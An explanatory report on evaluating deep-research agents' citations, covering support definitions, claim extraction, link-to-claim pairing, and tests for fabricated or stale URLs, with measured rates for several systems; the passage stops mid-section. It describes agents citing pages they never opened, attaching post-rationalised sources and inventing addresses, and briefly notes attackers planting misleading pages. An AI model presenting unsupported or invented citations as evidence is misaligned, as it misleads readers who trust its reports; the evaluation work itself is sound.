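# Checking Whether Deep-Research Agents' Citations Support Their Claims

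## What a citation check tests

A deep-research agent is an AI system that takes a question, runs many web searches, reads some of the pages it finds and writes a long report with links to its sources. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all offer one. The links let a reader rely on the report without redoing the research, if the linked pages support the sentences that cite them. A citation check tests whether they do. An evaluator, either a person or a program, compares one checkable statement from the finished report (a claim) with a page that the report cites for it.

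A citation check combines several tests, because a citation can fail at several points between the web page and the sentence that cites it.

### How an agent arrives at a citation

Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, reduce the agent to three actions: search, fetch and stop. The agent searches by sending a query to a search engine, which returns a ranked list of pages, each with a title, a web address and a short extract called a snippet. It fetches by sending one of those addresses and getting back the page's content. The agent keeps searching and fetching until it stops, and a language model then writes the report from the original question and the collected material. Most products also plan at the start, breaking the question into smaller queries, and revise as they read. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), which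 covers OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Elicit among others, finds that the field is converging on this loop.

An agent can link to a page without fetching it, because a search result already contains an address and a snippet of text, which is enough to write a sentence and add a link. Yu and colleagues list reliance on snippets among the typical failures of search agents. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) found that two agents had not opened most of the pages they cited. Fetching can also fail because the page is gone, the site blocks automated visitors, or the content is a video that the agent's software cannot read. When evidence runs short, the language model may fill the gap from its training with a sentence that looks like any other in the report.

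Real systems usually split the work among several agents. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, describe the common roles in open-source systems. A searcher compresses the retrieved pages into summaries and snippets, a researcher writes notes with citations from those summaries, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into the final report. They compare this to a game of telephone, since the content and the citations can be corrupted at each handover. For example, an orchestrator might write a sentence that rests on two sources but keep the link to only one. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes a similar chain of reader agents, an aggregator that merges their extracts into short reports, and a writer that turns source identifiers into a bibliography at the end.

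Anthropic describes its Research system as a lead agent that delegates to subagents working in parallel. According to ZenML, a software vendor summarising Anthropic's account, once the research has ended a separate citation agent goes over the documents and the report and decides where the links belong. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* also shows citation subagents in the architecture. So the component that picks the link may not be the one that wrote the sentence.

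Some outsiders can see more of this than others. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a widely used set of test tasks, judges the finished report because the agents' reasoning and retrieval are not transparent. Developers who call a model through a programming interface can see more. According to OpenAI's documentation, its web search tool logs searching, opening a page and finding text within a page as separate actions, and returns the cited URLs as annotations on the answer. Microsoft documents the same three actions, and each of its citation records contains the URL, the title and the stretch of text the link belongs to.

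### Five questions about one link

A check on a single claim and a single cited page can ask:

1. Does the address exist?
2. Did the agent open the page?
3. Can the evaluator obtain the same page that the agent had?
4. Does the page support the claim?
5. Did the claim come from that page?

In an invented example, a report on public transport contains the sentence "Bus ridership in the city rose 12% in 2025", with a link to a page of the city's transport authority. The only sentence about bus ridership on that page gives a 12% rise for the first half of 2025, compared with the same months of 2024, so the page doesn't support the claim about the full year.

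The address exists. The evaluator requests it and the server delivers a page. This rules out a fabricated address, one that the model made up, but a link to the authority's home page or to its lost-property office would have passed just as easily. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) treats failures of existence and failures of support as distinct for this reason, and notes that the existing benchmarks for deep research check support without checking whether the address ever existed. The two can also fail in opposite directions. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of financial reports, describes a real report that gave $35 billion as the price of Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys. Other sources confirmed the figure. The cited page could not be found, and the evaluators concluded from the Wayback Machine, a public archive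 of web pages, that it had never existed. (An archive can miss a page, so the conclusion is a little stronger than the evidence.)

Suppose the log shows that the agent ran a search but never opened the bus page. The search result had the title "Ridership 2025" and a snippet that broke off after "Bus ridership rose 12% in the". The error probably arose when the language model completed the phrase with the year from the title. Opening the page would not have guaranteed a better sentence, because an agent can receive the full text and still drop "the first half of". If the snippet had contained the whole sentence, the agent could have reported it correctly without opening the page.

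Next, the evaluator downloads the page again (a re-fetch), some months after the agent's visit and from a different machine, so the result may not match what the agent received. Suppose the authority has since replaced its sentence about the half-year with the full-year result. If that result is 12%, the evaluator finds full support for a claim that had no support when the agent wrote it. If it is 9%, the evaluator finds a contradiction that the agent could not have seen. If the site blocks automated visitors, the evaluator gets a block page and learns nothing about the claim. *CompareDR* (2026) instructs the judge (the person or model that decides on support) not to count a failed download as a contradiction, and lets the judge return "insufficient material" instead. DeepResearch Bench fetches each cited page again through an outside service and asks a language model whether the text supports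 the statement, so its verdict applies to whatever the service returned on the day of the check.

A page can fail to support a claim even when the address works, the page has not changed, and the evaluator has the right text. For example, the page might give a figure for six months while the report gives it for twelve. Such errors are easy to miss because the number, subject and year all match. *Deep FinResearch Bench* gives a real example of a similar error. A report stated that the UK's competition authority had closed its investigation into Amazon's marketplace in February 2024 and cited the government's page on the case. The timetable on that page gives the closure date as 3 November.

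A page can support a claim without being where the agent got it. If the bus sentence is corrected to "rose 12% in the first half of 2025", the authority's page supports it. But the agent may have taken the figure from a newspaper article, or the model may have produced it from training. Either way, the agent may have added the authority's page afterwards because it contains the same number. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) sets three conditions for a faithful citation: the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. In the paper's example, a model asked for the capital of Germany answers "Berlin" and cites a document that names Berlin as the capital. The output is the same whether the model read the answer there or produced it from memory and then looked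 for a document that agreed, which would make the citation post-rationalised.

People disagree about how much a claim's origin matters, and the answer depends on what the check is for. A reader who only wants to confirm the bus figure just needs to find it at the link. Someone deciding whether to trust the agent with many more questions has more reason to care about origin, since a model that chooses its claims before consulting any source would have written them with or without evidence. Wallat and colleagues make their case from law and medicine, where complex documents make support hard to check and people have to put more trust in the process.

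### What "support" means

Most of the work in a citation check is deciding whether the source supports the claim, so "support" needs a definition that two judges could apply to the same page with the same result. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021), a Google Research paper, introduced the usual starting point, a framework called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). In its core test, a judge decides whether a generic hearer would affirm "According to P, s", where P is the source and s is the statement.

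The full definition has four conditions:

- The system supplies the source along with the sentence.
- The sentence is understandable in its context, meaning the text before it and the time at which it was written.
- Rewritten so that it needs no earlier text, the sentence is a complete statement. (A question would fail here.)
- A generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, that the rewritten statement holds "according to" the source.

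The rewriting matters because sentences in running text often depend on the sentences around them. In the paper's example, a system has been answering questions about George Harrison's first solo album and then writes "He was 25 years old". This can't be checked on its own, so it is rewritten to say that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. The source doesn't mention his age, but it gives his date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968. The statement passes because simple arithmetic is allowed. Time also matters, because a sentence like "ridership rose 12% last year" means something different in January 2026 than in December 2025.

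A page supports a claim if a reader who has only that page and the claim's context would agree that the page says it. Rashkin and colleagues admit that this reader, the "generic hearer", is an idealisation. In their example, a source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but a judge who does not know that these three films make up the trilogy may still reject the claim, so even careful judges will sometimes disagree.

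Under the framework, a sentence is not fully attributable if it is misleadingly worded, leaves out important context or changes even a slight detail, so the bus claim fails. Newer instructions for automated judges add a middle verdict. In *Dr.Credit* (2026), the judge splits a claim into its material statements and returns "partial" when the page supports at least one of them but other content is missing or contradicted. That works well for "the company launched in 2024 and raised $10 million" when the page mentions only the launch. It is harder to apply to the bus claim. The page arguably gives partial support if the claim is split into "ridership rose" and "the rise over the year was 12%", but none if the claim is kept whole, since the year is what makes the number wrong. An evaluator has to decide how to handle such cases before the check starts, or the same error will get different verdicts.

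Singha Roy and colleagues call this kind of error scope expansion, where a report states a result without the condition under which it holds. They also point to a limit of checking one page at a time: every page cited for a claim can support it, and the claim can still overstate what the evidence shows. In one of their cases, a report concluded that one approach to image generation "appears more promising" than another, and two of the cited papers supported this. But one of the two also contained a table in which its own model did worse than the rival approach, and a third cited paper had results that qualified the conclusion. A judge who stops after finding a supporting passage can miss this other evidence.

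### Support and truth

A page can support a false claim. If the transport authority counted passengers twice whenever they changed buses, and the real rise in the first half of 2025 was 5%, then the corrected sentence is wrong even though the page fully supports it. A page can also fail to support a true claim. If the full-year figure turns out to be 12%, the original sentence was true, but the half-year page still did not support it.

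Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoid judging whether claims are true. They take the source as given and leave its quality to separate measures. Later judge instructions keep the same separation. *Dr.Credit* tells the judge to use no outside knowledge and to ignore how authoritative the source is. *CompareDR* asks for one verdict on the citation, based only on the originally cited material, and another on the fact, based on all available evidence. It forbids the judge from using additional sources to justify a bad citation. Without such a rule, a judge with outside knowledge that a claim is true could easily accept a citation to a page that never mentions it.

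A citation check tests whether a source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. Support is easier to judge because it only requires comparing two texts, while establishing truth may take a research project of its own. However, a report can pass the check and still be wrong if its sources are bad. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) studies how misleading pages lead deep-research reports to false conclusions. An attacker can plant such pages, and an agent that cites one accurately will pass the check.

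In their August 2026 survey, *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues also distinguish whether a claim is true from whether the cited evidence supports it. They find that no current benchmark checks the whole chain from the claim through the citation and the source passage to the reliability of the source, though they base this on a reading of the literature rather than a systematic count of benchmarks. DeepResearch Bench measures whether cited pages support statements, while ReportBench compares cited content with its sources and checks uncited statements against the web. Each covers part of the chain, and *CompareDR*'s paired verdicts cover somewhat more than either. Even the full chain covers less than the five questions above, because it doesn't include whether the agent opened the page or whether the evaluator is looking at the same text.

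## Extracting claims and pairing them with cited pages

Before judging support, the evaluator has to turn the report into claim-citation pairs, each made up of one claim and one page cited for it. This means finding the links, splitting the text into claims, matching links to claims, and usually removing repeats. Mistakes at this stage are hard to notice later, because a claim that was left out is never checked and a claim paired with the wrong page looks like the agent's error.

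An invented paragraph, which extends the bus example, shows how much room for choice there is:

> Bus ridership in the city rose 12% in the first half of 2025. The transport authority had cut fares in January and opened two new routes in March. The rise was the largest since 2011. (Link to the transport authority.) (Link to a newspaper.)

Suppose the authority's page gives the 12% rise, the fare cut and the new routes, and the newspaper article gives the 12% rise and the comparison with 2011. A reader who opens both links will find support for every claim in the paragraph.

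### Three extractors

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) build the list without a language model. Their parser reads the report as Markdown, a plain-text format that uses punctuation marks for headings, lists and links. It tidies the line breaks and removes blocks of code, where brackets could be mistaken for citations. Then it builds a syntax tree, an outline that labels each part of the document, and collects the links from it. It recognises links in the text, numbered markers, footnotes, addresses in angle brackets, and ranges such as 1–3, which it expands into three citations. Finally, it splits the text into sentences. It also applies a citation at the end of a passage to every earlier sentence in the passage that has no citation of its own. The bus paragraph has three sentences with two links at the end, so this rule gives six pairs.

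The parser always produces the same list from the same report, and anyone who doubts a pair can trace it to a rule. But it assigns links by position, not meaning. If the second bus sentence were "Public transport is the backbone of any modern city", the parser would still pair it with both pages, and a judge would probably record two failures. The parser also merges duplicate addresses but not duplicate claims, so a fact that appears with a link in a report's summary, body and conclusion produces three pairs.

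The parser also needs links in a format it recognises. Onweller and colleagues told their agents which citation format to follow, which makes parsing easier than it would be with a commercial product's output, but the three open models in their test still produced valid citations for only 17% to 40% of the questions. A parser on its own can't tell a report without citations from one whose citations it can't read.

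In FACT, a method from Du and colleagues, a language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) reads the report and returns a list of statements with the URLs cited for them. If several statements share a URL and describe exactly the same fact, the model keeps only one, so an agent can't get extra credit by repeating a well-supported figure. The same fact with links to two different pages stays on the list twice.

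Merging duplicate claims takes careful judgement. A report might say in its body that ridership rose 12% in the first half of 2025, and in its summary that ridership rose 12% in 2025, citing the transit authority both times. If the model treats these as duplicates and keeps only the version from the body, the check will miss the error in the summary.

FACT has another weak point before extraction starts. Chatbots with a search tool return citations in different formats, so Du and colleagues first rewrote the chatbots' reports, moving the citation markers to the end of the relevant sentences and adding a reference list. This makes the reports easier to compare, but it loses detail whenever the original record tied a link to only part of a sentence.

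*ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) also uses a language model, GPT-4o, but with tighter instructions. The model must find every statement that cites an outside source and return it as a single sentence with the source's URL. If the sentence has several links, the model lists it once for each. Taken literally, these instructions give two pairs for the bus paragraph, one matching the last sentence with the authority's page and the other matching it with the newspaper.

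Li and colleagues then instruct the model to extract factual claims that are not on the list of cited statements, which would include the first two sentences. They check these claims against the web at large, so they would not test whether the two cited pages support the 12% figure, although both contain it. The same can happen to a sentence with its own link if the model misses it the first time.

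So two reasonable extractors get six pairs and two pairs from the same paragraph. Other combinations of rules give other totals, and the share of supported items changes as well:

| Rules | Items to judge | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences; links reach back; each page judged alone | 6 pairs | 4 (67%) |
| Whole sentences; links cover their own sentence only; each page judged alone | 2 pairs (and 2 sentences without a link) | 1 (50%) |
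| Single facts; links reach back; each page judged alone | 8 pairs | 5 (63%) |
| Whole sentences; links reach back; both pages judged together | 3 claims | 3 (100%) |

The third row has eight pairs because the sentence about fares and routes contains two facts.

### Sentences, single facts and lost context

The amount of text treated as one claim affects the result of a citation check, as an error that Li and colleagues found in a report by OpenAI's agent shows. The report said that "Kulkarni *et al.* (2025) and others" had introduced a training method in which a model earns a reward of 1 if its database query returns the correct answer, and 0 otherwise. The cited paper describes a reward scheme for this kind of task, but Kulkarni is not one of its authors. If the extractor splits the sentence, the check produces a failure for the name and probably a pass for the method. Checking the whole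 sentence as one claim produces a single failure, which hides that the description of the method had a basis in the source.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, take the second route. They study how agents revise reports after feedback, and use GPT-4.1-mini to extract "atomic" claims, which each state a single fact. Checking these claims separately shows exactly which detail is wrong, but splitting a sentence can lose part of its meaning. "Ridership rose 12% because the authority cut fares" might become "ridership rose 12%" and "the authority cut fares". The authority's page supports both, but the causal claim, which most needed a source, is no longer checked.

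A larger unit can suit questions that ask for a list. *LongSearchEval* (Liu, Li and Tan, 2026) divides an agent's answer into "answer groups", each containing one item and all the links cited for it. For a question about hotels, a group might be one hotel with its price and location. The group passes only if the cited pages support every requirement that applies to it, so one wrong price fails the hotel. This rule is sensible for someone booking a room, but the result gives little information about how many of the individual facts were right.

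Any extractor that splits up text can separate a claim from the words that explain it. "The rise was the largest since 2011" does not say what rose. Onweller and colleagues give the judge only the sentence, without its citation markers, and the text of the cited page. If the sentence was about ridership but the page also reports the largest rise in rail fares since 2011, the judge may find support in the wrong passage. Bullet points can be separated from their headings in the same way. The entry "Ridership: +12%" is clear under the heading "First half of 2025" but has no date on its own.

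Chen and colleagues split the report at blank lines before extracting claims from each piece. If the model sees only one piece at a time, a paragraph that begins "The following year it fell by 3%" doesn't show what fell or in which year. A numbered citation may also be separated from its web address, which is often in a reference list at the end of the report.

The usual remedy is the rewriting step from Rashkin and colleagues' definition of support, which would turn the third bus sentence into "The 12% rise in bus ridership in the first half of 2025 was the largest since 2011." However, a language model that does the rewriting can introduce an error, for instance by shortening "the first half of 2025" to "2025", which is then counted against the agent. It can also correct the agent's mistake without flagging it. A safer method is to leave the claim in the agent's words and give the judge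 the surrounding paragraph and heading, with an instruction to judge only the marked claim. The judge then has more to read and may judge the neighbouring sentences too.

### Which claims a link covers

When a link ends a paragraph, it is usually unclear how many of the preceding sentences it is meant to support. Onweller and colleagues apply the link to the earlier uncited sentences because language models often use one reference for several related claims. Human writers do the same. But if the agent begins a paragraph with its own reasoning and cites a page only for the last sentence, this rule counts citations the agent never made. Applying each link only to its own sentence causes the opposite error, counting sentences that had a source as unsourced.

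A link in the middle of a sentence raises the same problem on a smaller scale. In "Ridership rose 12% (link), the largest rise since 2011", the link probably covers only the figure, but a method that checks whole sentences also tests whether the page supports "the largest rise since 2011".

An evaluator who runs the agent can avoid some of this by asking for a link directly after every statement. Li and colleagues used this format for the ordinary models in their test, partly because it keeps each link next to its claim when a program processes a long report in pieces. The check then measures how well the agent cites under that instruction. An evaluator who only has a finished report from a commercial product has to choose a rule for which sentences a link covers. One compromise is to test earlier sentences in a paragraph against the closing link, but count a mismatch as a missing citation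 instead of a false one. This favors the agent slightly, because a false citation that was meant to cover the whole paragraph is penalized only as a missing one.

### Several links on one claim

If a claim links to two pages, the evaluator can check whether each page supports it alone or whether the two support it together. FACT, ReportBench and the syntax-tree parser all lead to a separate verdict for each page. Chen and colleagues combine the content of all the pages cited for a claim and ask for one verdict, and Liu and colleagues do the same for each answer group.

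Judging each cited page separately marks some good citations as bad. If a report claims "Bus ridership grew faster in the city than in its neighbour" and links to each city's transport authority, neither page mentions the other city. Neither supports the comparison alone, so the claim gets two failures, even though a careful reader would accept it after opening both links. Deep-research reports are supposed to combine sources in this way, so separate judging especially penalizes the sentences that took the agent the most work.

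Joint judging doesn't catch irrelevant citations. If an agent cites five pages for a claim and only one supports it, the claim still passes, and the reader may open four irrelevant pages before finding the right one. Joint judging also needs a rule for sources that disagree. If one page reports a rise of 12% and another reports 9%, Chen and colleagues' judge must still label the whole claim "supported", "contradicted" or "insufficient".

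Whether to judge a claim's cited pages together or separately depends on what readers are meant to take from the links. Judging them together tests whether the cited evidence is enough to support the claim, which is what most readers need to know, while judging them separately tests whether each link belongs there. An evaluator with the budget can do both by judging the pages together first, then removing one page at a time to see whether the verdict changes. If it doesn't, the removed page is either irrelevant or a second source for the same fact, and a quick look at the page will usually show which.

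### Claims without a link

A list of claim-page pairs includes only claims with a citation, so an agent that cites three safe facts and leaves fifty others unsourced can score very well. FACT does not count the fifty unsourced claims. The syntax-tree parser would give many of them a link from later in the passage and leave the rest unscored.

Chen and colleagues extract every claim, with or without a link, and report two measures. One divides the number of supported claims by the number of cited claims, and the other divides it by the number of all claims. For OpenAI's agent, the two measures suggest that only about half of the claims had a link. In a different test, Li and colleagues counted cited and uncited statements directly. They found an average of 88 cited and 39 uncited statements per report for OpenAI's agent, and 96 and 50 for Google's, so around two-thirds of the statements had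 a link.

Part of that difference may come from the agents and the questions, since Chen and colleagues tested a smaller OpenAI model on other tasks. But the extractors differ too. Li and colleagues tell the model to leave out opinions, analysis, vague statements and common knowledge when it lists uncited claims, so they count fewer uncited claims than if they included every sentence without a link. Some filter is necessary, because nobody expects a source for "Paris is in France" or for the agent's own recommendation. But "common knowledge" is a loose standard, and a model trained on most of the web may apply it too broadly.

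### How often extraction goes wrong

Onweller et al., Li et al. and Du et al. report no error rate for any of the three extractors. They did have people check other parts of their methods, but those results don't test the whole process. Du et al. compared the model's verdicts with human ones on 100 statement-address pairs. The two agreed on 96% of the pairs that people considered supported and 92% of those they considered unsupported. But the pairs had already been extracted, so if the extractor had attached a claim to the wrong link, the human and the model would both have answered "not supported", and the mistake would have counted as agreement.

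In a larger audit by Liu and colleagues, of 946 answer groups from 200 responses, the reviewer agreed with 94.5% of the automatic verdicts. The reviewer kept the program's group boundaries, so the audit could not reveal answers that the program had split in the wrong place. The paper's separate audit of the agents' search records includes a rule for groups that were split or merged, which suggests that the problem does occur, but the paper gives no count.

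To measure extraction errors, people would have to mark up a sample of reports by hand, without seeing the program's list, and then count the pairs that the program missed, invented or matched to the wrong page. They would first have to agree on how much text counts as one claim and how much of the preceding text a link covers, or their own lists would differ as much as the rows of the table above.

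## Whether the cited address exists

A program can request thousands of cited addresses in minutes, so testing whether they exist is the easiest part of a citation check. Interpreting a failed request is harder. The agent may have made up the address, which would clearly be its fault, but the page may instead have gone offline after the agent read it, or the site may refuse automated visitors.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch try to separate made-up addresses from dead pages by looking up each failed address in the Wayback Machine (*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*).

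### The request and the archive lookup

Their program starts with a HEAD request, which gets a status code from a server without downloading the page. Some servers reject such requests, so after certain codes the program tries again with an ordinary request. Code 200 means success. Codes in the 400s and 500s mean an error, such as 404 for a page the server can't find or 429 for too many requests. The program counts these errors, timeouts and failed connections as non-resolving.

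The program doesn't count code 403 ("forbidden") as a failure, because academic publishers in particular often return it to automated visitors for pages that open normally in a browser.

For each non-resolving address, the program searches the Wayback Machine for a saved copy from any date. If there is one, the address is stale, meaning the page once existed but is now gone. If there isn't, Rao and colleagues call the address "hallucinated", which corresponds to "fabricated" in this report.

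Suppose the bus report cites a page called "Annual ridership 2025" on the transport authority's site, and the server returns 404. An archived copy would show that the page once existed. Without one, the test classifies the address as fabricated, even though the authority may have published the page and removed it a month later, before the archive crawled it.

### Fabricated and stale addresses in 2025 systems

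Rao and colleagues applied the full test to reports that Du and colleagues had collected for DeepResearch Bench. They analysed ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic: two deep-research agents and eight language models with a search tool. The abstract gives 53,090 addresses for these ten, but the counts for the individual systems add up to 23,269. The larger number probably covers all 23 systems in the dataset.

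Depending on the system, 5.4% to 18.5% of the cited addresses did not resolve, and 3.0% to 13.3% counted as fabricated. The table shows six of the ten systems.

| System | Addresses | Non-resolving | Fabricated | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
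| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |

Gemini's agent cited 113 addresses per question on average, and 13.3% of them, or about 15 per report, were fabricated. OpenAI's agent cited 41, of which one or two were fabricated.

Rao and colleagues find that two deep-research agents, taken together, fabricated 10.7% of the addresses they cited, compared with 4.8% for models with a search tool. But Gemini's agent supplied 73% of the agents' addresses, and OpenAI's agent did better than six of the eight search models. The higher rate therefore looks more like a difference between the two products than a fact about deep research. Rao and colleagues guess that OpenAI may restrict its agent to addresses it has visited, and that a long chain of reading and rewriting may lead a model to blend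 real addresses into plausible new ones. Nobody outside the companies can confirm either guess.

Four OpenAI search models together had about 109 failed addresses, and the archive held no copy of any of them, so none counted as stale. Rao and colleagues take this as a sign that these models write addresses without getting them from search results. But a fault in extraction could produce the same pattern. The program finds addresses by looking for text that begins with "http", and if it picks up a stray bracket or a tracking code at the end, the archive may have nothing under that exact address.

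The second dataset, ExpertQA, has 2,177 questions from experts in 32 fields. Gemini 2.5 Pro with search, along with two newer models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced 168,021 addresses for it. The paper reports only non-resolving rates for this dataset, which were 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Rao and colleagues took these addresses from the fields where each company's search tool lists its results, so the language model can't have invented them. The failures mostly reflect out-of-date search indexes and unreachable sites. These addresses would therefore make a good control group. If the archive lookup classified any of them as fabricated, that would be a false alarm, and the share of false alarms would show how far to trust the 13.3%.

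All the systems in the table date from 2025. Onweller and colleagues came closest to a newer measurement by requesting the links that newer models cited. For the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, between 94.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 100% (GPT-5.4) of the links worked. The researchers did no archive lookup, so their figures don't separate fabricated addresses from stale ones. Because they counted 403s and timeouts as failures, fabricated addresses that returned an error can make up at most 5.9% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's links. This is encouraging compared with the older Gemini agent's 18.5%, but Onweller and colleagues ran the models inside their own agent, with instructions on how to cite, so the result doesn't show how Google's current product behaves.

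### Errors in both directions

The test Rao and colleagues use makes errors in both directions. Some errors miss fabricated addresses and lower the measured fabricated rates, but gaps in the archive raise them by causing real addresses to be counted as fabricated. Rao and colleagues describe their rates as conservative lower bounds, which would hold if the errors were mostly missed fabrications.

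If a real page goes offline and the Wayback Machine never saved it, the test counts it as fabricated, which inflates the fabrication rate. Some publishers block the Wayback Machine, so more pages go unsaved. Rao and colleagues contradict themselves about the effect of missing copies. They write in a footnote that these inflate the fabricated count, but in their description of the method that incomplete coverage can make fabricated addresses look stale. The footnote is right, because an address counts as stale only if the archive has a copy of it.

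The size of this error depends on how many dead pages the archive missed, which the paper doesn't measure. If it missed one in five, the true stale share for Gemini's agent would be 6.5% instead of 5.2%, and its fabricated share would be 12.0% instead of 13.3%. The fabricated share for OpenAI's agent would fall from 3.5% to about 1.9%. If the archive missed 35% of dead pages, OpenAI's agent might not have fabricated any addresses. For the same to be true of Gemini's agent, the archive would have to have missed 72%.

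A working page can also end up in the fabricated group if it returns an error to the program and has no archived copy. Rao and colleagues used an automated browser to reopen 600 ExpertQA addresses whose status was unclear. They found that 99.1% of the addresses that had returned a 429 error were live, and that 52% of those where the connection had failed led to a working site. The main test counts both as failures, except for Reddit addresses in ExpertQA, which they assumed to be live after checking some by hand.

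*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026), which tests agents on unsolved biomedical questions, had the same problem on a larger scale. The first version of its existence check treated rate-limit failures as missing records and overcounted fabrication more than tenfold. Jeong fixed this by retrying the failed lookups and counting an item as fabricated only if the database had no record of it.

Setting aside code 403 has the opposite effect. In ExpertQA, 6.6% to 17.0% of each model's addresses returned this code. Rao and colleagues justify the exception with their browser audit, in which 99.7% of the 403 addresses were "not dead". But for 83.8% of them the browser met a paywall, a bot check or a similar barrier. A barrier shows that the site is running, not that the page exists, and a publisher that blocks automated visitors will usually block them at a made-up article address too.

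So the published rates are estimates that could be too high or too low. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, a 2026 study that adapts the test, uses more careful labels. It labels an address with no archived copy "likely" fabricated. If the program can't classify an address, the study labels it "unknown" and doesn't count it as evidence of fabrication.

### Soft 404s and the random-path probe

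A server can also return a success code for a page that doesn't exist, which is called a soft 404. Suppose the transport authority's server redirects every unknown address to its home page, which loads with code 200. The program would then record the made-up "Annual ridership 2025" link as working and never look it up in the archive.

An evaluator can find sites that return 200, the HTTP success code, for missing pages by requesting an address that can't exist. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, tried this on 1,507 sites by adding a random 16-character string to each site's address. Of the sites that answered, 13.1% returned 200. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 17.3% across five groups, which included popular sites, less popular sites and sites that publish lists of pages for AI systems to read.

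The text of a soft 404 doesn't always give it away. Zhang had a language model label the 172 successful responses, and it called 98 of them an error page or a substitute for the requested page. But it called 28 of them real content, because a home page or a list of articles looks normal to a reader who doesn't know what address was requested. (Success codes can hide other failures, such as bot checks and empty page frames.)

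The 13.1% allows a rough correction to the fabricated rates. Assume that agents' made-up addresses fall on sites like those in Zhang's sample, and that servers treat a plausible made-up address like a random one. Then 13.1% of fabricated addresses pass as working, and the test sees the other 86.9%:

true fabricated rate = measured fabricated rate ÷ (1 − 0.131)

This gives 13.3% ÷ 0.869 = 15.3% for Gemini's agent. The next table combines this figure with the example of an archive that missed one dead page in five.

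| Correction | Gemini deep research | OpenAI deep research |
|---|---|---|
| None (published rate) | 13.3% | 3.5% |
| 13.1% of fabricated addresses are soft 404s | 15.3% | 4.0% |
| The archive missed 20% of dead pages | 12.0% | 1.9% |
| Both | 13.8% | 2.1% |

The two errors nearly cancel for Gemini's agent, while the rate for OpenAI's agent drops by more than a third. OpenAI's agent has more stale addresses than fabricated ones, so gaps in the archive affect it more. Gemini's agent still has the higher rate in every row.

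The assumption about sites is weak because Zhang counted sites, whereas an agent's made-up addresses may cluster on a few large ones. A single publisher's server settings could then change the result by several points. Zhang's other data suggest a larger correction. Among 4,795 addresses cited in older ExpertQA answers, 11.8% were dead according to their status codes. The share rose to 16.0% after including error pages, substitute pages and parked domains (expired sites that now show a placeholder) that returned code 200, so a status check missed about a quarter of the losses. If it missed fabricated addresses as often, Gemini's rate would be about 18%. That is probably too high, because Zhang's automatic labels flagged many good pages as unusable, and most of the ExpertQA addresses were once real.

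Evaluators can use the same probe on a single citation by requesting a nonsense address on the cited site and comparing the response with the one from the cited address. If the two are nearly identical, the cited page probably doesn't exist. In Zhang's test, 133 of 170 soft 404s closely matched the response to a second nonsense request on the same site. However, the comparison caught only 1 of 11 cases in which a real page's address returned an error or substitute page, partly because Zhang had not probed the sites cited in ExpertQA. Evaluators can also check whether a long address redirects to a home page, which caught 4 of the 11.

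### Letting the model check its own links

Rao and colleagues also released urlhealth, an 83-line program that a model can call while it writes. It labels a URL live for a code 200, dead for a 404 with an archived copy, likely hallucinated for a 404 without one, and unknown for any other result. This is more cautious than their main test because a timeout or a 429 no longer counts against the model.

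Three models received the tool and 435 ExpertQA questions, and could replace bad links over several rounds. The share of addresses that did not resolve fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The improvement is probably real, but the final figures look a little too good. For GPT-5.1, the paper's breakdown lists 0.6% of addresses as dead, 1.8% as likely hallucinated and 19.7% as unknown. If the breakdown covers only the finished answers, confirmed failures total 2.4%. It may instead include addresses that the model proposed and later dropped, which would explain the difference from the final figures. The unknowns are a bigger gap either way, because the tool can't determine the status of about a fifth of GPT-5.1's addresses.

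The model also has to act on the tool's result. In an earlier trial, the smaller GPT-5-nano called the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had flagged, and 48 fabricated addresses remained after up to 14 rounds of correction.

This kind of correction makes a later existence check less informative. A model that replaces its links until they return 200 will keep any made-up address on a site with soft 404s, because the tool classifies it as live. It may also swap a made-up address for a real page that has little to do with the claim. Rao and colleagues measured only whether the addresses worked, so we can't tell from their experiment how often this happened.

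### Real records that don't support the claim

Jeong checked whether cited sources existed and whether they supported the claims. Three models (GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4) answered biomedical questions with access to ten research databases, and cited articles by their PubMed numbers and clinical trials by their registry numbers. About 35 of the 4,863 cited numbers, or 0.7%, did not exist.

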